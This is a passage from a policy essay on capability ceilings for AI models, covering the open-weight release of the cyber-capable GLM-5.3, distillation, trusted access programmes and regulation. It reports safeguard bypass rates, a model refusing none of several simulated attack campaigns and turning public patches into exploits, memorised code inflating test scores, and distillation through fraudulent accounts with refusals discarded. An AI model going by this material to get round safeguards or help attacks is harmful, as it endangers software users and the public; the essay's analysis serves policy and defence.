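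"Emergent" suggests that nobody aimed for the ability, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* largely reconciles the two accounts by reporting that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the model then became much better at exploiting them than the company had intended.

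Z.ai's scores fit this. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of the best American models. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by an Italian technology company, points out that CyberGym asks a model to trigger a known bug, which is easier than discovering a new one. On ExploitBench, the test with the 41 Chrome flaws, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, still well behind the strongest American models at about 77. That second jump is large enough to call "emergent", but the word is generous for a skill so close to the one Z.ai was training.

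The shared base model matters for ceilings because Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could have attempted the same training. CAISI's July test measured what GLM-5.2 could do at the time, but a month later, with further training, the same base could do more than twice as well on exploits. A developer who tests a model just before releasing its weights can likewise underestimate what it could be trained to do, unless the developer also tests the effects of further training.

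Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners early access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly delay a release of weights for safety reasons, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only on Z.ai's own servers, so only the trained refusals came with the weights when they were released in late August. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model. The model's download page has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

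CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. GLM-5.3 built 50 exploits out of a possible 410, and Mythos Preview built 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

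Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed, guarded models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see an unguarded open model as dangerous. Its choice of tests may reflect that. But outsiders have found much the same. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attack campaigns. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2 (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

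Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. GLM-5.3 had used code memorised from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined on a separate test of flaw-finding, and closed models do this too. Having memorised a program's earlier code makes it easier to spot a flaw that a tester has planted in it.

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag depend on the skill measured. It was under five months behind at building exploits, since Mythos Preview came out in April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader index of cyber ability. Z.ai seems to have caught up fastest at building exploits, where it trained most intensively.

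Closed models have since improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, never did. Astra appeared in September, so if open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one could do the same sometime between January and April 2027.

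### Two months without a disaster

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, doubts that the release of GLM-5.3 did much harm. He argued that the model had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so alarming, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of any change. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. In his view, a leak would have led to more attacks, but only by speeding up what was already happening.

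Lambert (2026) revisited this argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of critical flaws in widely used software that people had begun to call "Black October". He still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and grants that "fine" undersold a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he considers that industry a poor indicator because thieves have always targeted it. He does not link the theft or the software flaws to GLM-5.3.

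In an experiment published that week, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) examined the days between Mozilla publishing a fix for its Firefox browser and users receiving it. Working almost without help, GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build attacks that could steal files from anyone who visited a web page. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and that Firefox 159 closed the gap. Lambert replies that an attacker would still have to lure people to the page, and that a working exploit is only one stage of a crime.

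Two months is a short time, and victims often discover or disclose a break-in much later, but Lambert's evidence still counts against the strongest predictions. If openly releasing a model near Mythos Preview's level had been enough to bring down public infrastructure, somebody would probably have noticed by December. The reasons for this comparative calm apply mainly to software, where most attacks are limited in size and defenders can repair the damage and fix the vulnerability. They don't apply to a contagious pathogen.

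### Learning from a rival's answers

Competitors can also close the gap by distillation, which here means training their own model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The student learns to predict the teacher's answers as it would any other text, so it doesn't need the teacher's weights. It learns far more from answers that include written reasoning than from bare answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

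Whether the student inherits a ceiling depends on its training before distillation. A student that starts from random weights lacks the knowledge that the teacher lacks, as in distillation after unlearning. But a competitor starts with a model it has pretrained on its own data, including whatever virology the web contains. Distillation then adds the teacher's skill at planning, coding and reasoning. The resulting student has its own knowledge of viruses, something close to the teacher's general ability, and no ceiling.

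Refusals do not carry over reliably either. The company collecting the answers can simply throw away the ones in which the teacher refused.

A ceiling still protects against one form of copying, in which a competitor jailbreaks a guarded model, collects its dangerous answers in bulk and trains on them. A model that lacks the dangerous ability can't produce those answers. This protection would matter most for novel weapons, because an ability that exists in one model and in no published text can spread only through that model's weights or answers. It adds little for known weapons, since a competitor can get the same facts from the papers that the model's developer filtered out.

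### Asking open developers to build ceilings

The most direct response is to put ceilings in the open-weight models themselves. Unlike a classifier, a ceiling stays with the weights when they are copied. Even if a determined group could train the ceiling away, it would still apply to everyone who downloads the model and doesn't retrain it.

Asking open developers to filter out dangerous knowledge is reasonable in biology. Filtering adds little to the cost of training, few customers would miss the removed knowledge, and an open developer gains hardly any business from a model that can help make a pathogen more dangerous. The same request has almost no chance of success in hacking. Z.ai trained for the skill, advertised the scores, and presented the release as help for defenders. That claim had some basis, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models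 after guardrails had stopped American models from helping. A developer that left out security knowledge would have a worse product and some reason to think it had made its customers less safe.

The larger difficulty is that nearly every developer has to take part. Suppose ten companies can release a sufficiently strong model and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of including a good ceiling. The chance that all ten do so is

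0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so there would probably still be at least one model without a ceiling, and one is enough. Companies do copy one another's practices, which would improve these odds, but the number of companies able to train such a model will also grow.

### Stopping the release

If voluntary ceilings leave gaps, governments could try to keep dangerous models from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare advanced AI to the materials for weapons of mass destruction, which rival states have long cooperated to keep from terrorists even while threatening one another. They propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, that companies protect model weights from theft, and that models have built-in safeguards against misuse. Publishing the weights of a model that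 could help make a pathogen would defeat all three measures.

The comparison works well for motives. China has as much to fear from an engineered pandemic as the United States does, and Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese company accepts that some releases need caution. The comparison works less well for materials, because uranium is heavy, detectable and used up, while a file of weights can be copied in an afternoon. Chips are physical and easier to track, but controls on them limit training and large-scale use far more than they limit a single user. noze describes software that runs all 753 billion weights of GLM-5.2 on about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as it runs. The software is slow, but that might not deter a patient attacker.

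Governments have hardly begun to address open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models covers certain closed models but, so far, no open ones. The models that are easiest to withdraw therefore get the strictest scrutiny. In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models too. An American rule could not stop a release in Beijing, but it could keep American hosting companies from offering the model. A commentary in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on security instead.

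That may be true of hacking, but it doesn't hold in general. Only a handful of companies can currently train an open-weight model near the frontier, so an agreement among them is at least possible. It could also be narrow, leaving companies free to publish any model that gives no substantial help with a pandemic weapon, even after a serious attempt to fine-tune it for that purpose. OpenAI applied roughly this test to gpt-oss.

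Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on password-locked models, has argued that even a dangerous release can do more good than harm. He accepts that publishing a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons could be expected to kill people. But he thinks publishing it would also help reduce risks he considers larger, above all that of losing control of AI systems. Researchers outside the big companies can study open weights in ways that a company's servers do not allow, and the public gets a clearer idea of what AI can do. He holds this view tentatively, and for models roughly as capable as those of 2025.

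The weak point in Greenblatt's reasoning is that expected deaths could grow much faster than research benefits as models get stronger. An outside researcher learns a good deal from open access to a moderately strong model, and somewhat more from a stronger one. But once a model can replace a team of specialists, the danger could rise from an occasional failed attempt to a pandemic. Someone could therefore consistently accept the reasoning for GLM-5.3 and reject it for a superintelligence. The same benefits might also be available at less risk if outside researchers got deep access to closed models, or if companies opened everything except the target domain.

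### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that controls on a given level of ability get harder to maintain every year. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive to train, but better methods and cheaper chips soon lower the cost. If the cost fell threefold a year, a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $12 million four years later. Governments that wanted to stop the ability from spreading to everyone would have to watch thousands of organisations, then small groups, then individuals, and would end up with something like Bostrom's freedom tags. Toner would rather use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous ability first appearing and nearly everyone having it, to make society more resilient.

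Toner's proposal conflicts with capability ceilings because the buffer exists only if somebody sees the ability coming. If every leading company left pathogen design out of its models, nobody would learn from them when AI had become good at it, and vaccine designers and security agencies would have no advance warning. The first model with the ability might be an open-weight one. Mythos Preview shows how the buffer should work. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived. A company could have both a ceiling and a buffer by keeping a full-strength version for testing and defence and giving the public a version with the ceiling.

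The earlier formula, which gave 80 catastrophes a year without a ceiling, also shows how much preparation would have to achieve. If closed assistants have perfect ceilings and an open-weight model without one follows four to seven months later, the ceilings prevent between 27 and 47 catastrophes. They then stop helping, because *q*, the chance of getting round the ceiling, becomes 1 for everybody. To meet the target of one catastrophe in a thousand years, outside defences would have to lower *s*, the chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 800,000, the same 80,000-fold reduction that the ceiling had to provide. Unlike ceilings, defences can also make a successful attack much smaller, which the formula leaves out.

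**Patched software** is the defence that best fits into a few months. AI helps a great deal with finding flaws, but fixing them is slower. On 18 August, noze found that Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws discovered by the company and its partners. All but 53 were still secret, mostly to give maintainers time for repairs. People also have to sort real flaws from false alarms. In one search that noze describes, 759 crashes led to nine confirmed new vulnerabilities. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published fix, as in the Firefox experiment, so developers would have to ship each fix almost as soon as they publish it, and users and hospitals would have to install it just as quickly. Old equipment that nobody can update stays vulnerable however long the lag is.

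**DNA-order screening** could also improve within months, because the software exists and mainly lacks a requirement to use it. Screening also has to keep up with AI design tools. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that some screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The update helped, but 3 per cent is a large gap by the standard of 1 in 800,000. Screening orders also doesn't cover DNA that laboratories make on their own machines, unless those machines screen it too.

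**Detection** takes longer to build and works against pathogens that nobody has predicted. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a city's wastewater and look for any sequence that is growing exponentially, whether or not it matches a known disease. If infections double every three days, catching an outbreak two weeks sooner means the response begins with about 1/25 as many infections (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). A few cities could start within one lag. Covering most of the world's large airports and cities would take years and require money that governments have been reluctant to spend between pandemics.

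**Vaccines** are the hardest to fit into the lag. For COVID-19, nearly 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's authorisation of the first fully tested vaccine, longer than any recent estimate of the lag. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants to cut this to 100 days. Most of the time saved has to come from preparation, such as testing vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping factories ready. Nobody can vaccinate people against a pathogen that does not exist yet, so the first months of an outbreak would depend on good masks, clean indoor air and stockpiles that work against almost any airborne pathogen.

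Superintelligence could make the buffer much more useful. If cyber ability came to double every month, a lag of four to seven months would put closed assistants 16 to 128 times ahead, and defenders could use that lead to check and rewrite most of the world's important software. They could also design a vaccine in an afternoon, but they would still have to test it on people, manufacture it and persuade several billion people to take it, and the open-weight model would arrive four to seven months after the closed one regardless.

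## Pressure for full-strength versions

The developer also has to keep the ceiling in place under pressure from its own customers and government. Some of them will have good reasons for wanting the full-strength version, and some will be hard to refuse.

### Who wants the ceiling lifted

The most sympathetic requests come from people who work in the restricted fields. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that Fable 5 would pass questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or cheap subscriptions to academic and nonprofit laboratories, but said that biologists and chemists would have to stay with its Opus models for now because Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development. Vaccine designers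 therefore could not use the company's strongest public model for their work, although physicists could.

Security staff have the same complaint, and they also have to defend against attackers. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," said Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, according to SecurityBrief. Lambert was welcoming ArmorCode's admission to an Anthropic access programme, which is good publicity for the company. But the complaint is fair, because attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3 since August.

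A provider that loses customers to a less limited rival has a commercial reason to remove its ceiling. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want tools at least as good as their adversaries'. Some people have no use for the forbidden abilities but want them because somebody else might have them. Every exception a company grants gives these people another reason to ask for one.

### How trusted access works

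Companies have so far answered such requests with trusted access programmes.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it had chosen so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, based in more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

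The company also takes applications through its Cyber Verification Program, which started in April with Claude Opus 4.7, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that replaced the single original tier in October. All three include Mythos models.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

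Red Team Access also allows writing exploits and breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations can get it, and each can include up to 75 people, who must pass background checks run by the organisation. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A small firm without one must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

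Specialized Access is for teams that test systems like power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Members in every tier remain under the biology safeguards.

Access for biology has expanded more slowly. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version that kept the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones. It set up the programme with the US government and has since enrolled the first participants. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites life scientists to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

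OpenAI relied on applications from the start. In April 2026 it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. The current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, and customers cannot get access by paying for it. Adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, but normally only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from some models but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised hacking model, requires a further approval.

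OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and to name someone who will watch for insider threats. OpenAI can suspend the organisation's access whenever it judges this necessary.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Who decides | Number admitted | How the company watches use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that maintain critical software | Anthropic, working with the US government | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | 30-day record of conversations since Mythos 5 |
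| Cyber Verification Program | Security workers; organisations only in the upper tiers | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | No total given; 75 or 25 people per organisation in the upper tiers | Stored records and human review of automatic alerts, with some exemptions |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science researchers | Anthropic; it set up the access with the US government | No total given | 30-day record by default |
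| Daybreak | Adults for Blue; organisations for Red | OpenAI | No total given; thousands of people planned in April | Identity checks and monitoring |
| OpenAI biology access | Organisations with a suitable research mission | OpenAI | No total given | The customer monitors its own staff and reports misuse |

The earlier formula for expected catastrophes gives some idea of how good the vetting has to be. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Suppose 300,000 people got full-strength help with biology, and that 1 in 10 million of them wanted to commit mass murder, the same made-up share as before. They are trained, so let half of the attackers succeed instead of a tenth:

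300,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × 1 × 0.5 = 0.015 catastrophes a year

This is 15 times the target of 0.001, so vetting and monitoring would have to stop 14 of every 15 attackers. That is far easier than the 80,000-fold reduction a ceiling for the whole public has to provide.

The calculation assumes that murderers are no more likely than anyone else to apply. If all 800 would-be murderers in the world applied and the company wrongly admitted one in a hundred, eight would get in. Even if only a tenth of those succeeded, there would be 0.8 catastrophes a year. Requiring photo ID would not stop them. Requiring a job in a working laboratory would stop most, since few of them could get one, but it would not stop a scientist who already had one. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a researcher at the army's own biodefence laboratory.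 The people Anthropic said it had blocked in September 2026 over possible weapons work were also scientists.

### A full-strength copy for registered users

All of these programmes loosen use restrictions, so a company can admit a new member by changing the safeguards around a model it already runs. A model with a true capability ceiling lacks the extra capability altogether, so the company would have to give a vetted user a model with different weights.

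A developer could meet demand for a full-strength version by following Kyle O'Brien's proposal to train a copy of the filtered model on the discarded documents, for registered users only. The developer would make the copy before post-training, then post-train each version separately. O'Brien thinks the public version might still be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate in the restricted subject.

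Starting from the filtered model matters because it means the public version never learns the subject. If a developer trained the full-strength model first and then used unlearning to make the public one, much of the knowledge would remain in the public weights.

The extra pretraining should take little computation. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage, so training on them once would add roughly 8 per cent. Post-training and safety testing would add more expense, because the developer has to do both twice for every release. Controlling access to virology, hacking and nuclear physics separately would require up to eight versions (2 × 2 × 2), one for each combination. Removable modules like those in GRAM would avoid the need for separate versions, but nobody has tried them on a frontier model.

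A second set of weights helps most against theft, since stealing the public weights, unlike stealing Fable's, would not give a thief the full-strength version. The dual-use copy would have so few users that the company could keep it on a few closely guarded machines. But the copy would have to exist, and anyone able to pressure the company would know about it.

### Armed forces and governments

Governments are the customers best able to apply such pressure. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

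After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump banned Anthropic across the government and that Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

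The courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the wider bans and struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

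A capability ceiling would have changed little in this dispute. An autonomous weapon needs ordinary skills like planning and recognising objects, and a surveillance system needs to summarise text. No developer could remove those skills and still have a useful assistant. The dispute is also weak evidence about demand for help with pathogens, which the Pentagon was not requesting. Nearly every state has renounced biological weapons by treaty, so a request for full-strength biology capabilities would probably come from a biodefence laboratory and might be sincere.

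The case does show how far a government may go when a company limits what it can do. A ceiling would at least address Hegseth's worry about surprise, since the buyer could test the model beforehand and find out what it lacked. It would also give the company some protection. Staff can switch off a classifier within minutes of an official's order, but adding a missing ability takes a training run, specialist data and the cooperation of several people, any of whom might object. A determined government could still do this work itself if it had the model's weights.

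The same administration wanted stronger limits for everybody else. Three months after blacklisting Anthropic, it forced Fable and Mythos offline because it thought Fable's safeguards were too weak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it relented on terms that required Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the government's request. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. States that have nuclear weapons try to keep others from getting them and seldom give up their own. A government that thinks this way may well support a ceiling on the public's assistants, provided the ceiling doesn't apply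 to its own.

### Models that never leave the company

Developers already have full-strength versions that they do not sell. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The attack on encryption standards that Anthropic disclosed that month also came from unreleased models.

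Keeping a model inside the company that built it reduces the number of people who can misuse it from billions to a few thousand. But it does not protect against theft or against a model its developers cannot control. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Internal models also weaken the case for a ceiling as a fair bargain in which everyone gives up the same few abilities. The company's researchers would keep the abilities the public gave up, and would be best placed to see what those abilities can do. The company could also profit from its full-strength version without selling access, by designing drugs or finding flaws in a competitor's product. Meta and OpenAI both say they want to avoid leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few companies, and full-strength internal models would be a narrower form of that concentration. To prevent it, a developer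 would have to build the ceiling into the first model it trains and give nobody a full-strength copy, including vaccine researchers.

### A game between two providers

To illustrate the commercial pressure, suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar assistants and each earns 5 units of profit a year. If only one removes its ceiling, it takes 2 units of profit a year from the other. Once either company does this, attackers have a source of help, and each company expects to lose 1.5 units a year to lawsuits, emergency rules and public anger. A second full-strength assistant adds nothing to that loss, because attackers need only one. The table lists A's profit first.

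| | B keeps its ceiling | B drops its ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its ceiling** | 5, 5 | 1.5, 5.5 |
| **A drops its ceiling** | 5.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |

If B keeps its ceiling, A earns 5.5 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping it. If B drops its ceiling, A earns 3.5 by dropping its own and 1.5 by keeping it. A does better by dropping its ceiling either way, and so does B. Each ends up with 3.5, although each would have earned 5 if both had kept their ceilings. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

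A regulator could fine any company that drops its ceiling. With a fine of 1 unit, a company that drops its ceiling alone earns only 4.5, so neither company wants to move first. But if B has already dropped its ceiling, A still does better by following, earning 2.5 instead of 1.5. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both companies keep their ceilings and one where both drop them, and a company may drop its ceiling because it fears its rival will. Only a fine above 2 units makes keeping the ceiling the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 8 units, which is more than a year's profit.

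A rule that an inspector can enforce on both companies stops either from dropping its ceiling and leaves each with 5 units. Both companies should therefore want the rule, even if each would break a voluntary promise. But if a third company outside the rule drops its ceiling and takes 2 units from each of them, they are left with 1.5 each, the same as a company that keeps its ceiling alone, and they will lobby to have the rule removed.

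Companies also meet in the market year after year, which helps. Suppose each threatens to drop its ceiling for good if the other does. Breaking the agreement then gains 0.5 units this year and loses 1.5 in every later year. Let *d* be the value a company puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. Keeping the ceiling pays if

0.5 ≤ 1.5 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

which holds whenever *d* is at least 0.25, a condition that almost any company meets. But the threat works only if each company can see what the other sells. A secret full-strength version for an intelligence agency would escape it.

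The numbers are invented, but they show which quantities matter. In biology, few customers would leave for an assistant that can design pathogens, so the business at stake may be well below 2 units. If it is below 1.5, neither company gains by moving first, even without a fine. A crude ceiling that also damages drug development puts more business at stake, so a more precise one is commercially safer as well as more useful. In hacking, a lot of business is at stake, and Z.ai advertised the skill.

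The payoffs also leave out the people who would die, because each company counts only its own financial losses from a catastrophe. A pandemic would do far more harm to everyone else. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, would add some of that harm to the company's payoffs. But no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, so the threat of liability has a limit.

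### Two classes of user

Trusted access relieves this pressure by letting a company sell the full-strength version to some customers. It also creates two classes of user, and private companies decide who belongs to which. An applicant rejected by Anthropic can apply again after seven days, but only to Anthropic. Independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers complained in June that Washington held a "kill switch" for tools Europe had come to depend on.

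How much power a ceiling shifts to people with the full-strength version depends on which ability it limits. Zuckerberg's example of inequality was a person with a superintelligent lawyer facing someone without one. A ceiling on pathogen design would leave everybody's lawyer, doctor and accountant intact, and people outside the laboratory would lose very little power to those inside it. A ceiling on hacking or military planning, though also narrow, could create a small but powerful upper class. Anyone with the full-strength version of hacking, for example, could read other people's messages or steal their designs.

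A capability ceiling may also leave defenders without help. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for this reason during a breach. In June, Anthropic's 200 Glasswing partners were at most about one in a thousand of those it expected to need access. The others included hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software, and their attackers may be running an open-weight model without safeguards.

One response is to license people to use full-strength versions, as countries license doctors to prescribe dangerous drugs. A public body would publish the requirements, hear appeals and issue a licence that every provider had to accept. This would be fairer but slower than leaving the decision to a company. It would also leave out people in countries without such a body, unless other governments recognised one another's licences.

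Another possibility is shared control, in which no single party can unlock the full-strength version. A company could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five institutions so that any three can decrypt them together. If each institution has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

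or about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single keeper. Institutions in one country are not independent, though, because one government can lean on all five. The key also protects the weights only until somebody decrypts them to run the model.

The easiest response to this pressure is to give everyone the full-strength version's results without giving them access to it. Anthropic reasons in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest misuse happens when a user can talk to the model directly. Its scanning product therefore runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Security companies are building similar tools, and Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits for open-source projects.

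A true ceiling on everyone's assistant fits well with guarded full-strength systems that return only a finished result. An assistant that can't exploit software could send code to such a system and get back only a patch. In biology, a similar service could accept a sample from an outbreak and return a vaccine design. These services would help most with routine defence and least with original research, where nobody knows in advance which questions they will need to ask. The Firefox experiment also showed that a patch helps attackers until everyone has installed it.

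### Keeping ceilings universal

Licences and defensive services both rely on the full-strength version being unavailable elsewhere. To guarantee that, somebody would have to stop every company and government from training a dangerous model without a ceiling.

Computing power is the easiest thing to control. Pretraining a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for one chip, this would take about 35,000 chips 100 days. That many chips need a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity, and only a few companies make them. Governments could license the sites and require chips to report their location.

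Removing a ceiling takes far less computing than pretraining. The fine-tuning run described earlier used 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 100 chips for half a day. A rule requiring companies to report any training above 10²⁵ operations would cover the pretraining but not the fine-tuning, which used less than 1/5,000 of that amount. Computing controls can therefore help ensure that new frontier models start out with ceilings, but they cannot ensure that the ceilings remain. To keep them in place, regulators would also have to stop the weights from spreading, by banning the release of open weights above some level of ability and guarding closed weights against theft.

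Inspectors would have to check that a ceiling is real. They could examine the filtered training data, confirm that the model on sale is the one the company trained, and fine-tune a copy to see how fast the missing ability comes back. They would need examples of the forbidden material, and probably a full-strength model for comparison, so the inspectorate would hold what it was meant to keep from everyone else. It would also have to look for undeclared training runs, including military ones.

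States have a poor record here. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. Chemical and nuclear treaties do have inspectors, who can look for factories and materials, but a file of model weights is much easier to hide. Even at home, the US government's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary, with developers offering the government a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, according to Sobhan.

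*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts how an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone in June, which shows that enforcement by one country can be both far-reaching and crude. Other governments have little reason to accept a universal ceiling if Washington alone can turn assistants off. They might accept an international body, but the United States and China would both have to let it into their most secret data centres.

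Such an inspectorate would bring back some of the central authority that universal assistants were meant to avoid. How much depends mostly on how many capabilities are forbidden. If it only checked frontier models for pathogen design, it would visit a few dozen sites and would not need to know what anyone asks an assistant. That would be hardly more intrusive than inspecting nuclear plants. If hacking were also forbidden, the inspectorate would have to judge most software work. AI research might be forbidden too, because an assistant with that skill can build another without a ceiling. The inspectorate would then have to supervise a large part of computing.

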